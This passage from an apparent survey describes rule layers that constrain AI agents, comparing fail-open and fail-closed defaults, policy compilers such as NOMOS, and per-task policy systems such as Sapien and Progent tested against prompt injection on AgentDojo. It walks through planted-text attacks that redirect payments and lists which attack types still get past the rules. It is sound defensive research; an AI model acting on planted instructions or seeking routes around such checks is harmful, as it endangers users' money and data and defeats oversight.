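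Failing closed can also cause harm partway through a task. Suppose the rule layer fails after an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight but before it has booked the new one. Blocking the booking leaves the customer with no flight. A developer can reduce this risk by having the agent book the new flight first, where the policy allows it.

### Deciding by what can be undone

A single setting for the whole agent ignores large differences in $h$. A wrong baggage record and a deleted database may both break the policy, but staff can correct the baggage record in a minute. The developer can instead choose a response for each tool:

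| Call | Harm if it breaks the policy | Response while the check is down |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a flight | Usually none | Allow |
| Add a bag | Staff can correct the record | Allow, and check it afterwards |
| Cancel a reservation | Another customer may take the seat | Hold until the check is back |
| Send money or delete storage | Possibly permanent | Refuse, or ask a person |

At PocketOS, failing closed on deletions would only have delayed a routine task. If a service provider makes an action easier to undo, as Railway did by delaying deletions, a developer can move that action to a more lenient row, as long as someone checks it in time.

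Whether an action can be undone does not fully determine whether it is safe to allow. Reading a file changes nothing, but if the agent then emails confidential data to an attacker, nobody can undo the disclosure. Allowing lookups is safer if the tools that send information out of the company stay blocked.

The fallback also has to work without the component that has failed. In June 2025, an emergency override that lets users disconnect from Cloudflare's WARP service stopped working because it relied on the same storage that had failed. In 2019, Cloudflare's engineers had trouble reaching their own control panel because the login system was down too. An agent's fallback could be a short list of tools in the harness, the program that runs the agent's loop, so that it needs neither the rule engine nor its database.

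The refusal message should tell the agent that the check is unavailable, not that the action is forbidden. Otherwise the agent may give the customer a false reason for the refusal or look for another route to the same result. If many agents retry at once, they could also overload a rule layer that is still recovering, as the restarts did at Google, so the harness should space out their retries.

Claude Code uses both defaults. Developers can add rules through hooks, small programs that run before a tool call and can block it. According to Anthropic's documentation from July 2025, a hook blocks the call if it exits with code 2, but the call goes ahead after any other error code. A Python program that crashes normally exits with code 1, so a buggy hook fails open. The guide at claude.nagdy.me describes a newer setting, `onFailure`, that lets developers block the action when a hook fails, but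 most failed hooks still let it proceed by default.

Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, fails closed. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it denies an action if the server that reviews the action returns no verdict. The agent can still make calls that skip this review, most of which are easy to undo. A developer who writes a hook to prevent deletions has to make it fail closed explicitly, because a crash in the hook would otherwise let the deletion run.

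## Rules compiled by a language model from a written policy

Many companies already have a written policy, so they could have a language model translate it into rules instead of paying programmers to write and update them. But a rule layer enforces a bad translation as strictly as a good one. *NOMOS*, a compiler that Yu, Kim and Choi of the company Corners presented in 2026, limits the risk of a bad translation by giving the model one narrow job and checking its output with ordinary software. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, its rules cut the share of database changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. But the software checks only whether a rule can work, not whether it matches the policy, and one of the ten airline rules blocks cabin upgrades that the policy allows.

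### From a sentence to a rule

Each compiled rule consists of a condition, the tools it guards and the policy sentence it came from. Some rules are prohibitions, which block a call while the condition is true, for example while a ticket is in basic economy. Others are preconditions, which block a call until the condition becomes true, for example until the customer has confirmed. When information is missing, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition blocks it, so the compiler prefers preconditions for clauses about consent and authorisation.

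The compiler works in four passes:

1. Parse: software splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each came from.
2. Extract: a language model reads each clause and proposes candidate rules.
3. Resolve: software repairs or rejects candidates that cannot work.
4. Materialize: software writes the surviving rules to a file, along with a report of every repair and rejection.

Only the extraction pass uses a model, and the model writes no code. People draw up a closed list of conditions and program a test for each one. The list has 34 conditions in total for the airline, the shop and the telephone company in τ²-bench. The model can only pick a condition from this list and name the tools that the condition should block. For "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", it picks `cabin_is_basic_economy` and names the tool `update_reservation_flights`. Software then works out from the condition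 whether the rule is a prohibition or a precondition. In an earlier version, the model phrased its rules freely, and some of them blocked exactly what the policy permitted. This error reportedly disappeared once the model had to use the list.

The model's output varies from run to run, even at temperature 0, so the compiler runs the extraction five times and keeps a rule only if most runs agree on its type, condition and tools. The vote removes accidental errors, but it can't correct a misreading that recurs in every run.

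This division of labour reduces the human work, but someone who understands both the policy and the database still has to write the conditions. The compiler can't enforce a clause that needs a condition missing from the list. If a policy change uses existing conditions, the company only has to run the compiler again.

### What counts as a fact

When the agent proposes a tool call, the rule layer checks the conditions against a store of facts drawn only from tool results and the user's messages. The agent's statements never enter the store, so if planted text leads the agent to claim that the customer has approved a transfer, the claim doesn't affect the rule layer's decision.

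The store also treats each confirmation as valid for one attempted change. In one recorded conversation, a customer approved a booking, but the agent's call to make it failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without asking, and the rule layer blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent then apologised for a "system restriction" and transferred the customer to a human colleague, although it could have asked the customer to confirm again.

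The researchers defend the rule by arguing that an agent that retries on its own may drift from what the customer approved. That concern is reasonable, but here the customer had agreed to the booking and still didn't get it. If the refusal message had included an instruction to ask for a new confirmation, the agent might have completed the booking.

### A rule that locked out every customer

Under the shop's policy, the agent must authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation by looking up their account, either by email address or by name and zip code. From this clause, the model proposed a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including `find_user_id_by_email` and `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, the two tools used for authentication. No customer could have been authenticated, so the agent could never have used any of its tools.

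The compiler finds this fault with two tables that people write along with the list of conditions. The first, Enable, lists the tools that can satisfy or clear each condition. The second, Reads, lists the arguments that each condition needs from a call. Let $T$ be the set of tools that a rule guards, $\pi$ its condition, and $P_t$ the arguments that tool $t$ accepts. The compiler keeps only the tools in

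$$T' = \{\,t \in T : t \notin \text{Enable}(\pi) \ \text{ and } \ (\text{Reads}(\pi) = \emptyset \ \text{ or } \ \text{Reads}(\pi) \cap P_t \neq \emptyset)\,\}$$

The first requirement exempts any tool the agent needs in order to satisfy the rule. The second exempts tools whose calls don't contain the information the condition tests. If the rule no longer covers any tools, the compiler rejects it. In the authentication example, the compiler exempted the two account lookups and left ten other tools guarded, which is what the clause was meant to do.

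The check only compares names, so it takes milliseconds and needs no model. Its results depend on the tables, so if the person who wrote them had forgotten to list one of the lookups under Enable, that lookup would have stayed blocked.

### How often the extracted rules could not work

The small open model gemma-4-26B proposed 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop. The compiler found these structural defects:

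| Defect | Example | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would satisfy it | Authentication required before authenticating | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for lookups | Customer must approve a flight-status check | 5 | 0 |
| Tests an argument the tool lacks | Insurance rule applied to flight changes | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that nothing can satisfy | Authentication required where no tool provides it | 5 | 0 |
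| Covers all tools indiscriminately | Compensation rule applied to bookings | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

Only ten airline rules and five shop rules survived, but defects explain a small part of that drop. The compiler ran the extraction five times and merged the resulting duplicates, 42 among the airline candidates and 45 among the shop candidates. The vote removed three more airline candidates and one more shop candidate. The model named only tools that exist, but its defective rules combined them with real conditions in ways that could not work, which makes these rules harder to spot by reading.

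To test the effect of the checks, the researchers collected a new set of candidates and compiled it repeatedly with different checks switched off. With every check on, the compiler produced eight airline rules and four shop rules, all of which could function. With every check off, it produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could not function, and five shop rules, three of which could not. The rules that could not function included the authentication deadlock. Turning off the argument check alone let three broken airline rules through.

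The researchers graded these rules with a separate program, but it tests for several of the same faults that the checks remove, so a perfect score with the checks on is unsurprising. The more useful result is that most of the rules were faulty without the checks.

The frontier model seems to have made fewer structural errors than the small one, but its rules still needed checking. When the researchers had it extract the airline rules, at a cost of $1.02, six of its 91 candidate rules tested an argument that the tool lacks. Another required authentication, for which the airline has no tool, and would have stopped the agent from working at all by refusing calls to all 14 tools. The rule layer repeats most of the checks whenever it loads a file, and it discarded this rule.

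### Replaying old conversations

A rule can pass all these checks and still do the opposite of what the policy requires. The telephone company's policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. During development, the compiler turned this into a rule that blocks payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed because its condition existed, the tool accepted the right argument, and the rule could be satisfied.

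The researchers caught the error by replaying recorded conversations of an agent that had worked without rules. For each rule and tool, they counted how many calls the rule would have refused in successful runs. A useful rule should rarely block such calls. The billing rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, and about half of all successful runs included such a request. The same rule applied to the tool that reactivates a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The developers could therefore remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on the reactivation tool.

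The replay needs no model, because the rules return the same result for a recorded call as for a live one. But it can't show how the agent would have responded to a refusal, since the recording continues unchanged. It also needs enough recorded calls. One of the 40 combinations in the airline and shop rule sets never came up in a successful run, so the replay couldn't test it.

The method flags a combination when it refuses at least 90% of calls. No airline or shop rule reached 90%, although the rules would have refused five of the six bookings in successful airline runs. Most refusals in the replay occurred because the agent made several changes after a single confirmation. The researchers chose the 90% threshold with the billing rule in mind. That rule is the only fault the replay has caught, so it is still unclear how many other wrong rules the replay would find.

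### What the checks miss

The replay missed the airline's basic-economy rule. The compiled rule blocks every call to `update_reservation_flights` for a basic-economy ticket, even one that only upgrades the cabin. In the replay, it refused 15 calls from successful runs, all of which changed only the cabin. At least four were legitimate, while the other 11 may have broken different clauses, such as one about how the agent must present the price. The refusals were too small a share of the tool's calls to reach the 90% threshold.

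Comparing the compiled rules with hand-written ones didn't expose the mistake either. The researchers had written a reference set of 16 airline rules, which also refused all 228 recorded calls that the compiled rules refused. But the reference set contains the same overly broad basic-economy rule. A person and a model had misread the clause in the same way, so their agreement didn't show that the rule was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used as an additional judge, noticed three of the four clear errors and repeated the misreading in the fourth.

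The compiler also checks each rule separately, so two rules can still block each other. Suppose one rule blocks order lookups until the customer has authenticated, and another blocks the authentication tools until the agent has looked up an order. Each rule passes the check because it doesn't block the tool needed to meet its own condition, but together they block order lookups and authentication permanently. The researchers built a two-rule file with this kind of fault, and the rule layer accepted it.

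A check of the whole file could detect such deadlocks. It would start with the set $C_0$ of tools whose rules don't depend on another tool, and then repeatedly add the tools that these can unlock:

$$C_{n+1} = \{\,t : \text{Enable}(\pi) \cap C_n \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every condition } \pi \text{ on } t \text{ that a tool must satisfy}\,\}$$

Once the set stops growing, the agent can never use a tool outside it. In the example, neither lookup would enter the set. This calculation is no harder than the existing checks, but it would still depend on a correct Enable table.

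The model can also miss rules. It proposed candidate rules from only six of the eight sections in the airline's policy and eight of the 12 in the shop's. Some of the remaining sections may contain nothing that a rule could check. But if the model overlooks a clause that a rule could enforce, the compiler has no candidate to examine, and the rule layer allows every breach of that clause.

### Results on the airline and the shop

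The researchers tested the rules with gemma-4-26B as both the agent and the simulated customer. They measured violations with their hand-written reference rules, because using the compiled rules would have meant checking those rules against themselves.

| | Airline, no rules | Airline, rules | Shop, no rules | Shop, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
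| The same, if one "yes" can cover several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Runs completed correctly | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed in every attempt | 20.0% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.8% |

The third row matters because the agent's most common violation was to change the database without a fresh confirmation. The confirmation rule accounted for 61% of all blocks at the airline and 84% at the shop. The policy requires the agent to list the details and get a "yes" before it changes anything, but it is unclear whether one "yes" can cover two changes announced together. If it can, the agent broke the policy much less often without the rules, but the rules still reduced violations by a factor of 14 at the airline and 2.6 at the shop.

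The reference rules had gaps too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 160 calls, and its verdicts matched the reference rules only about half the time. The researchers checked the 77 disagreements over clauses in the reference set against the records. In 30 of them, the model got a fact wrong, for example by treating a booking made 23 hours earlier as too old for free cancellation within 24 hours. Another 43 were about how to read the confirmation clause. In three cases, the reference rules had missed a violation at the shop, such as a refund to the wrong card. The researchers added two rules to cover these cases, which raised the shop's measured violation rate with compiled rules from 3.3% to 6.9%. The compiler had also missed these two clauses, which account for 21 of the 40 remaining violations.

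The effect on task success is less certain. At the airline, success on a single attempt rose by 8.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +18.0. The gain is clearer when the agent has to succeed two, three or four times in a row. At the shop, success hardly changed, but the benchmark counts some runs that break the policy as fully successful. If only runs without violations count as successful, the rules raise the shop's score from 41.0% to 47.8%. Most of that gain disappears if one confirmation can cover several changes.

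With the same ten rules, a second agent, Llama-3.3-70B, went from completing 22.8% of runs correctly to 46.8%. But it carried out only 28 changes in 250 runs, while the rules blocked 250 attempts. Because 24 of the airline's 50 tasks require no change to the database, an agent that never changed anything could score up to 48%. Much of the gain probably came from blocking changes in tasks that required none. The airline's gain is therefore weak evidence that the rules would help a customer who is entitled to a change.

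The compiled rules did at least as well as the alternatives. The 16 hand-written rules had a success rate of 42.8%, and the frontier model's rules 46.4%. Only the difference from the hand-written rules is statistically clear, and only barely. A rebuilt version of PolicyGuard, Kang and colleagues' design in which a language model reads the conversation before approving each change, reached 47.2%, but it needed 347 additional model calls in 250 runs and made the average run 74% longer. The compiled rules take about three microseconds per decision.

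Other researchers can inspect the compiled rules, which the paper prints in full, but they can't reproduce the compilation because Corners has not released the compiler or the instructions it gives the model.

### Letting the model write the conditions

The closed list prevents some errors by limiting what the model can write. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) had given the model more freedom. Each of its rules has a trigger (such as a robot's attempt to pour something), a check, and a response (such as stopping or asking the user). OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules and the Python code for the checks after seeing three sample rules. For the household robot and the coding agent, it also saw a tenth of the dangerous cases. Its rules for the robot had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, where recall is the share of dangerous cases that the rules caught. But the paper also gives 95.56%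 as the share of dangerous cases that the rules stopped, which would make it the recall, so it is unclear whether the rules more often missed dangerous cases or flagged safe ones.

When o1 was asked to prevent harmful spills, it wrote a rule that banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant. The researchers' own rule checked whether the robot was pouring onto something that was allowed to get wet. For a coding agent, o1's rules stopped 87.26% of risky programs but tended to protect only the sensitive files that appeared in the examples. For self-driving cars, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, but one rule limited speed in fog and rain only in the fast lane.

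The structural checks in *NOMOS* would not catch these errors, because a ban on pouring uses a real tool and can function properly. Replaying ordinary household tasks might reveal the error. Newer systems also make errors in both directions. *PolicyLLM* (2026), which compiles policies into decision graphs and validates them with a logic solver, had the best scores of ten methods on a compliance benchmark, with 77% precision and 72% recall.

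### Richer rules and proofs

FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, uses a more expressive language called Datalog, in which rules derive new facts from known ones. This allows a rule to follow a chain of events of any length:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, earlier), Tainted(earlier).
```

The first line marks untrusted input as tainted, and the second extends the mark to everything that depends on it. Another rule can then block an email that depends on both an untrusted web page and a secret file, however many steps separate the email from those sources. A language model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but *NOMOS* stresses that the translation has no formal guarantee. The researchers therefore check that every relevant clause has a rule (coverage) and that every rule has a supporting clause (faithfulness), and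 they also review the translation by hand.

FORGE's policies avoid two of the errors described above. Its basic-economy rule blocks a call only if the flights change, so customers can still upgrade, and its shop policy exempts the authentication tools from the authentication requirement. With these policies, the average success rate of three frontier models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% at the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% at the shop. The airline gain came mostly from GPT-5.2, which rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

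But a richer language doesn't settle how to interpret a policy. FORGE's airline rules and the compiled rules in *NOMOS* encode the same policy sentence differently. FORGE accepts any earlier confirmation in the conversation, even one for a different reservation, while the *NOMOS* rules require a new confirmation for every change. FORGE's rules also omit the requirement that agents make only one tool call at a time. Agents broke this requirement in about a third of the airline turns in which they called tools, with or without FORGE.

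Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a mathematical proof. A model writes a Python function that allows or refuses an action, along with a separate list of constraints that the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or lets a model choose the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then generates tests and revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on the number of attempts. Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove the statement

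$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

which means that if the inputs satisfy the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$, the result of the function $p$ satisfies $C_{\text{post}}$. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

In a test of who may see which patient records in an intensive care unit, all of VeriGuard's decisions were correct, compared with 81.0% of those made by hand-coded rules. The proofs' contribution is less clear, because when Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time in a test with attacks, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof step. Each check also relies on a language model to read the agent's conversation and fill in the function's arguments. The function always gives the same answer for the same arguments, but the model may extract the wrong ones.

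The proof also shows only that the function satisfies the constraints, which a model wrote. Suppose the model misreads the basic-economy clause and writes a constraint requiring the function to refuse every update to such a ticket. A function that does so would pass the proof but wrongly prevent customers from upgrading their cabin. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that users have to check by hand whether the constraints match their intent.

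## Rules a language model writes for each task

An airline can write one policy for its booking agent because its customers all want the same few things. No single policy suits a general assistant with access to its user's email, files and bank account. A fixed rule that allows transfers lets an attacker steal money by planting instructions in an email that the assistant reads when asked to "summarise my inbox", while a rule that forbids transfers blocks requests such as "refund the person who paid me last week". Several research groups therefore have a language model write new rules for each request, which ordinary software then enforces. These rules block most attacks in tests, but they are weak when the request leaves out a detail the rules need.

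### Rules drawn from the request

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) named the approach in *Contextual Agent Security*. Before the agent starts work, a separate model reads the user's request, the tool documentation and any other information the developer trusts, such as the user's name and folder names. It then writes a policy that lists which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. The agent may later read emails and web pages that contain planted text, but the model that writes the policy never reads them.

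In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deleting anything. Each rule has a written reason that a person can check. The subject-line rule would block a reply to an urgent email with the subject "Server down", even though the rules look sensible.

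Tsai and Bagdasarian tried a prototype on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files by email, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both the agent and the rule writer.

| Policy | Tasks completed (average of 20) | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

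The last column is based on a single planted email, which told the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. With a policy for each task, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails, but the permissive fixed policy also let it forward them while sorting the inbox.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in 2025, predates Sapien and restricts the agent more tightly. A model that sees only the request writes the whole task as a program in a limited form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security policies before each tool call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) calls agents of this type plan-then-execute. A trusted planner fixes the tool calls before anything untrusted enters, so planted text can't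 add a step to the plan.

However, the plan can't easily adapt. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that fixed plans can be too strict when the agent only discovers the right target while working. According to *NOMOS*, CaMeL's protection lowered task completion by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python makes the programs hard to analyse in advance, so it is difficult to guarantee where information will flow.

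### A policy for one refund

Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues presented in October 2026, lets the agent choose its own steps within a set of permitted call sequences. The policy language extends regular expressions, the notation programmers use to describe patterns in text:

```
a . b     first a, then b
a + b     either a or b
a*        a any number of times
a || b    both, with their steps interleaved in any order
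a@x       a, with its arguments and result stored as x
```

A policy can also attach a condition to an argument, written as a short Python function that may use stored results. This matters for the refund, because the request doesn't contain the recipient's name or the amount. The agent learns both from the transaction history. Tiffany and colleagues describe the refund policy only in words, but in their notation it could look like this:

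```
list_transactions@history . send_money(
    recipient=PREDICATE(paid_me),
    amount=PREDICATE(amount_received))

def paid_me(recipient):
    return any(p.sender == recipient
               for p in received_last_week(history.result))

def amount_received(amount):
    return any(p.amount == amount
               for p in received_last_week(history.result))
```

The helper `received_last_week` selects the payments the user received last week. Suppose Ana paid the user $40 on Tuesday, and an attacker has hidden text in the description of an older transaction that tells the agent to send $900 to Eve.

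1. The agent calls `list_transactions`. The policy requires this call first, so Sapien allows it and stores the result as `history`.
2. The agent follows the planted instruction and calls `send_money` with Eve and $900. Eve did not pay the user last week, so `paid_me` returns false and Sapien blocks the call. It tells the agent which argument failed and includes the code of the condition.
3. The agent calls `send_money` with Ana and $40. Both conditions hold, so the transfer goes through. The policy contains no further calls, so Sapien would now block even a second $40 to Ana.

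A plain list of permitted tools would not have stopped the transfer to Eve, because the refund also needs `send_money`. For the task "summarise my inbox", a policy would contain only the tools for reading email, so Sapien would block every transfer.

This version of the refund policy still has a gap because each condition checks only one argument. If Ben had also paid the user $900 that week, the policy would allow a $900 transfer to Ana. An attacker could exploit this by paying the user one dollar to become a permitted recipient of Ben's $900. A more careful rule writer would also require that only one person had paid that week, as the words "the person" imply.

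Sapien also has to handle calls that fit a policy in more than one way. Suppose the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, in either order. Both jobs start with a search of the inbox, so after one search Sapien can't tell which job the agent has begun. It keeps a set $C$ of possibilities, each of which pairs a position $q$ in the policy with the values $\rho$ stored on the way there. A call to tool $a$ with arguments $p$ is allowed if it fits at least one of them:

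$$\text{allow}(a, p) \iff \exists\,(q, \rho) \in C:\ \text{a step from } q \text{ calls } a \text{, and its conditions on } p \text{ hold given } \rho$$

When the agent forwards an email, Sapien drops any possibility in which the stored search result is not the one with Acme's invoice.

### Parts filled in later and questions for a judge

Some requests depend on text that the rule writer isn't allowed to read. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out the tasks in their manager's email. Sapien leaves a hole in the policy for such cases. If the user says "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", the policy at first allows only one call, which fetches that page:

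```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

Once the page arrives, `gen_todo` passes its text to the rule writer, which writes rules for the tasks on the list and inserts them into the hole. The rule writer is now reading outside material. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this still respects the user's intent, because the user has delegated the instructions to the page. An attacker who can edit the list can add a task without having to trick a model. The argument works well for a private list, but a user may not know who else can edit a shared page.

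Other conditions require judgement. If the user wants a summary of `notes.md` emailed to Alice, ordinary code can check that the agent has read the file and that the email goes to Alice, but not that the summary is faithful. A Sapien policy can send that one yes-or-no question to a judging model, which receives only the notes and the draft email. Planted text in the notes might cause a wrong answer, but the answer can only add a restriction, so the email would still go only to Alice.

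### Assuming the worst about the agent

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulations of an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking, each with 11 to 28 tools. The attacks are instructions planted in data that the tools return, such as an email or a bill. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks, which take dozens of steps and involve 32 applications with more than 600 tools. It includes no attacks, so the researchers wrote 212. In one, the user wants a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants a candidate's rejection to read "strong hire".

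One Toolathlon tool, which runs any Python code, was banned for all agents. As with the command line at PocketOS, a condition on the arguments can't determine what an arbitrary program will do.

Most tests of such defences plant the attacker's text and count how often the attack succeeds, so the result depends partly on how well the model itself resists the text. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker fully controls the agent, and checked whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every judging model always approves, and that any hole filled from text the attacker controls permits everything. Only the initial rule writer, and later rule writing from clean text, had to work as intended.

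The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the policy banned a tool it needed. They counted it as successful if the policy allowed the attack sequence supplied with AgentDojo, or if Gemini 3.8 Flash, given the policy and the goal, found another sequence the policy allowed. They decided the remaining cases by hand. For comparison, they had a model write a simple list of permitted tools for each task.

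| Attacks ruled out | Tool list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The tool list does well on AgentDojo because many attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. On Toolathlon, the attacks misuse tools that the task requires, so conditions on the tools' arguments and order matter much more. The 85% figure comes from Claude Opus 5 on only 40 attacks. The 64.6% figure from the full set is a firmer estimate, but it covers only one model.

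Agents completed only slightly fewer tasks under the stricter rules. Agents using Sapien finished one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than unrestricted agents. On the full Toolathlon set, the success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. On the 20 tasks that all four models attempted, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

When a policy made a task fail, the cause was often a wrong assumption about data the rule-writing model couldn't access. One condition required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the request, but the database entry was "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of blocks with a single retry. On AgentDojo, the policy usually blocked the one call needed to complete the task, and 11 of the 20 runs with a block failed.

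Detailed rules can also let an agent do more than a list of allowed tools would. In one task, the user asked the agent to carry out an emailed to-do list. The model writing the tool list banned sending email because it could leak data, so the task failed when the to-do list required a reply. Sapien left part of its rules blank until it had read the to-do list, then allowed email only to the person who sent it.

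Sapien's main drawback is that tasks take longer. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. On AgentDojo, average times were 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 without it. The AgentDojo slowdown came mostly from writing the policy, which could take longer than the task itself.

### What still gets through

Of the attacks that Sapien's policies allowed, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depend on the meaning of text. Typically, the agent makes a call that the task needs, to the right destination, but with harmful content. For example, a rule can ensure that the agent writes the interview summary to the correct file, but not that the summary reports a rejection correctly. This group also includes requests such as "follow the instructions in this notice", where the attacker can edit the notice. One AgentDojo attack only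 asks the agent to say a particular sentence, which involves no tool call. It accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on that benchmark.

Another 16% of the successful AgentDojo attacks exploited reading tools, which the rule writer often leaves unrestricted so that the agent can explore. One attacker's goal was only to get the agent to visit a web address. On Toolathlon, the remaining 16% of successful attacks exploited rules that were looser than necessary. For example, some rules named the folder the agent could write to but not the file, so an attacker could change other files in that folder.

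### "Pay the bill, like last month"

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an older system in which a model also writes rules for each task, but each rule covers only a single call and can't refer to the result of an earlier one. To take account of new information, a model reads the results of tool calls and proposes changes to the rules.

Those results may contain planted text, so a solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

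$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any other change would permit something new, so a person must approve it or a setting chosen in advance must allow it. Planted text can therefore mislead the model but can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with gpt-4o. The share of attacks that reached the attacker's goal fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the system automatically approved every wider policy. With the initial rules and no updates, the rate was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from the rules written from the request. The rate fell to zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the policies.

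Yu, Kim and Choi ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with rules that *NOMOS* had compiled from a one-page bank policy before any request arrived. The agent in every test was gemma-4-26B, which also wrote Progent's rules. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. AgentDojo's built-in tool filter has a model choose the necessary tools at the start of each task.

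| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Tool filter | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent's per-task rules | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| Document-based rules | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The banking suite has only 16 user tasks, so the gap in benign utility between Progent and the document-based rules could be due to chance. The gap in tasks completed under attack is larger and statistically significant.

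Sixteen attacks succeeded against Progent. Nine of them occurred in a single task, in which the user asks the agent to pay the bill "like last month". Three involved a request to pay a bill in a named file, and four involved requests to refund someone in the transaction history. None of these requests contains an account number, so a model that reads only the request can write a rule that allows the payment but can't specify the right recipient. The rule leaves the recipient open, and a payment to the attacker's account passes the check.

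The bank policy adds the missing limit by letting the agent pay only people whom the account holder has named or who already appear in the transaction history. The agent can therefore pay last month's payee but not the attacker. Sapien's language could express a similar limit for this one task by storing the history and requiring the recipient to match the one in last month's payment.

The bill in the file is a harder case because the correct account number appears only in the same document as the attacker's. In one run, the file contained instructions to send money to the attacker's account and include the name of the user's music streaming service. The agent tried to send $50 with the subject "Spotify Premium", and the rule blocked it. But the rule also blocks the legitimate payment, so the bill stays unpaid.

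In eight of 288 runs, planted text led the agent to pay someone already in the transaction history. The rule allows such payments, and the table still shows 0% because the benchmark doesn't count them as successful attacks. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, planted text led to such payments in 11 of 140 runs. In one task, the user had only asked a question, but the agent sent $40,000 in four instalments.

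A policy written for that question would not have needed to allow any transfer. Each kind of rule can therefore block calls that the other would miss, and Progent lets a developer combine them. Any call that the fixed policy forbids stays forbidden, even if the rules for the task permit it.

### A repair that stopped the attacks and most of the work

AgentDojo doesn't include written policies, so Yu, Kim and Choi wrote a one-page policy for each suite. Companies with vaguer policies might get weaker rules. The results also differed greatly between suites.

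| Suite | Attack success, without → with rules | Benign utility, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

Slack's rules were less strict at first. They let 15 of 105 attacks succeed, and benign utility was 57.1%. One rule was supposed to stop the agent from contacting anyone the user hadn't named, but it checked only an argument called `recipient`. The tools for posting to a channel or inviting a new member have no `recipient` argument, so the rule never applied to them.

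The compiler's argument check found the mismatch and substituted a broader condition that examines any target of a call, such as a channel or a person. After this repair, none of the 105 attacks succeeded, but benign utility fell from 57.1% to 14.3% because the new condition blocked much of the legitimate work that the broken rule had allowed.

A typical Slack task is to summarise an article that Bob posted and send it to the team. The user doesn't give the link, so the agent has to find it in a message, where an attacker would also put one. A rule that allows only targets named by the user has to block both Bob's link and the attacker's. Performance fell much less on Travel tasks because users usually name the hotel or restaurant they want.

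A policy written for the individual task could be more precise, letting the agent open only a link from Bob's messages. This would protect the user from links that strangers post, but not from an attacker who can send messages as Bob.

### A model guarding a model

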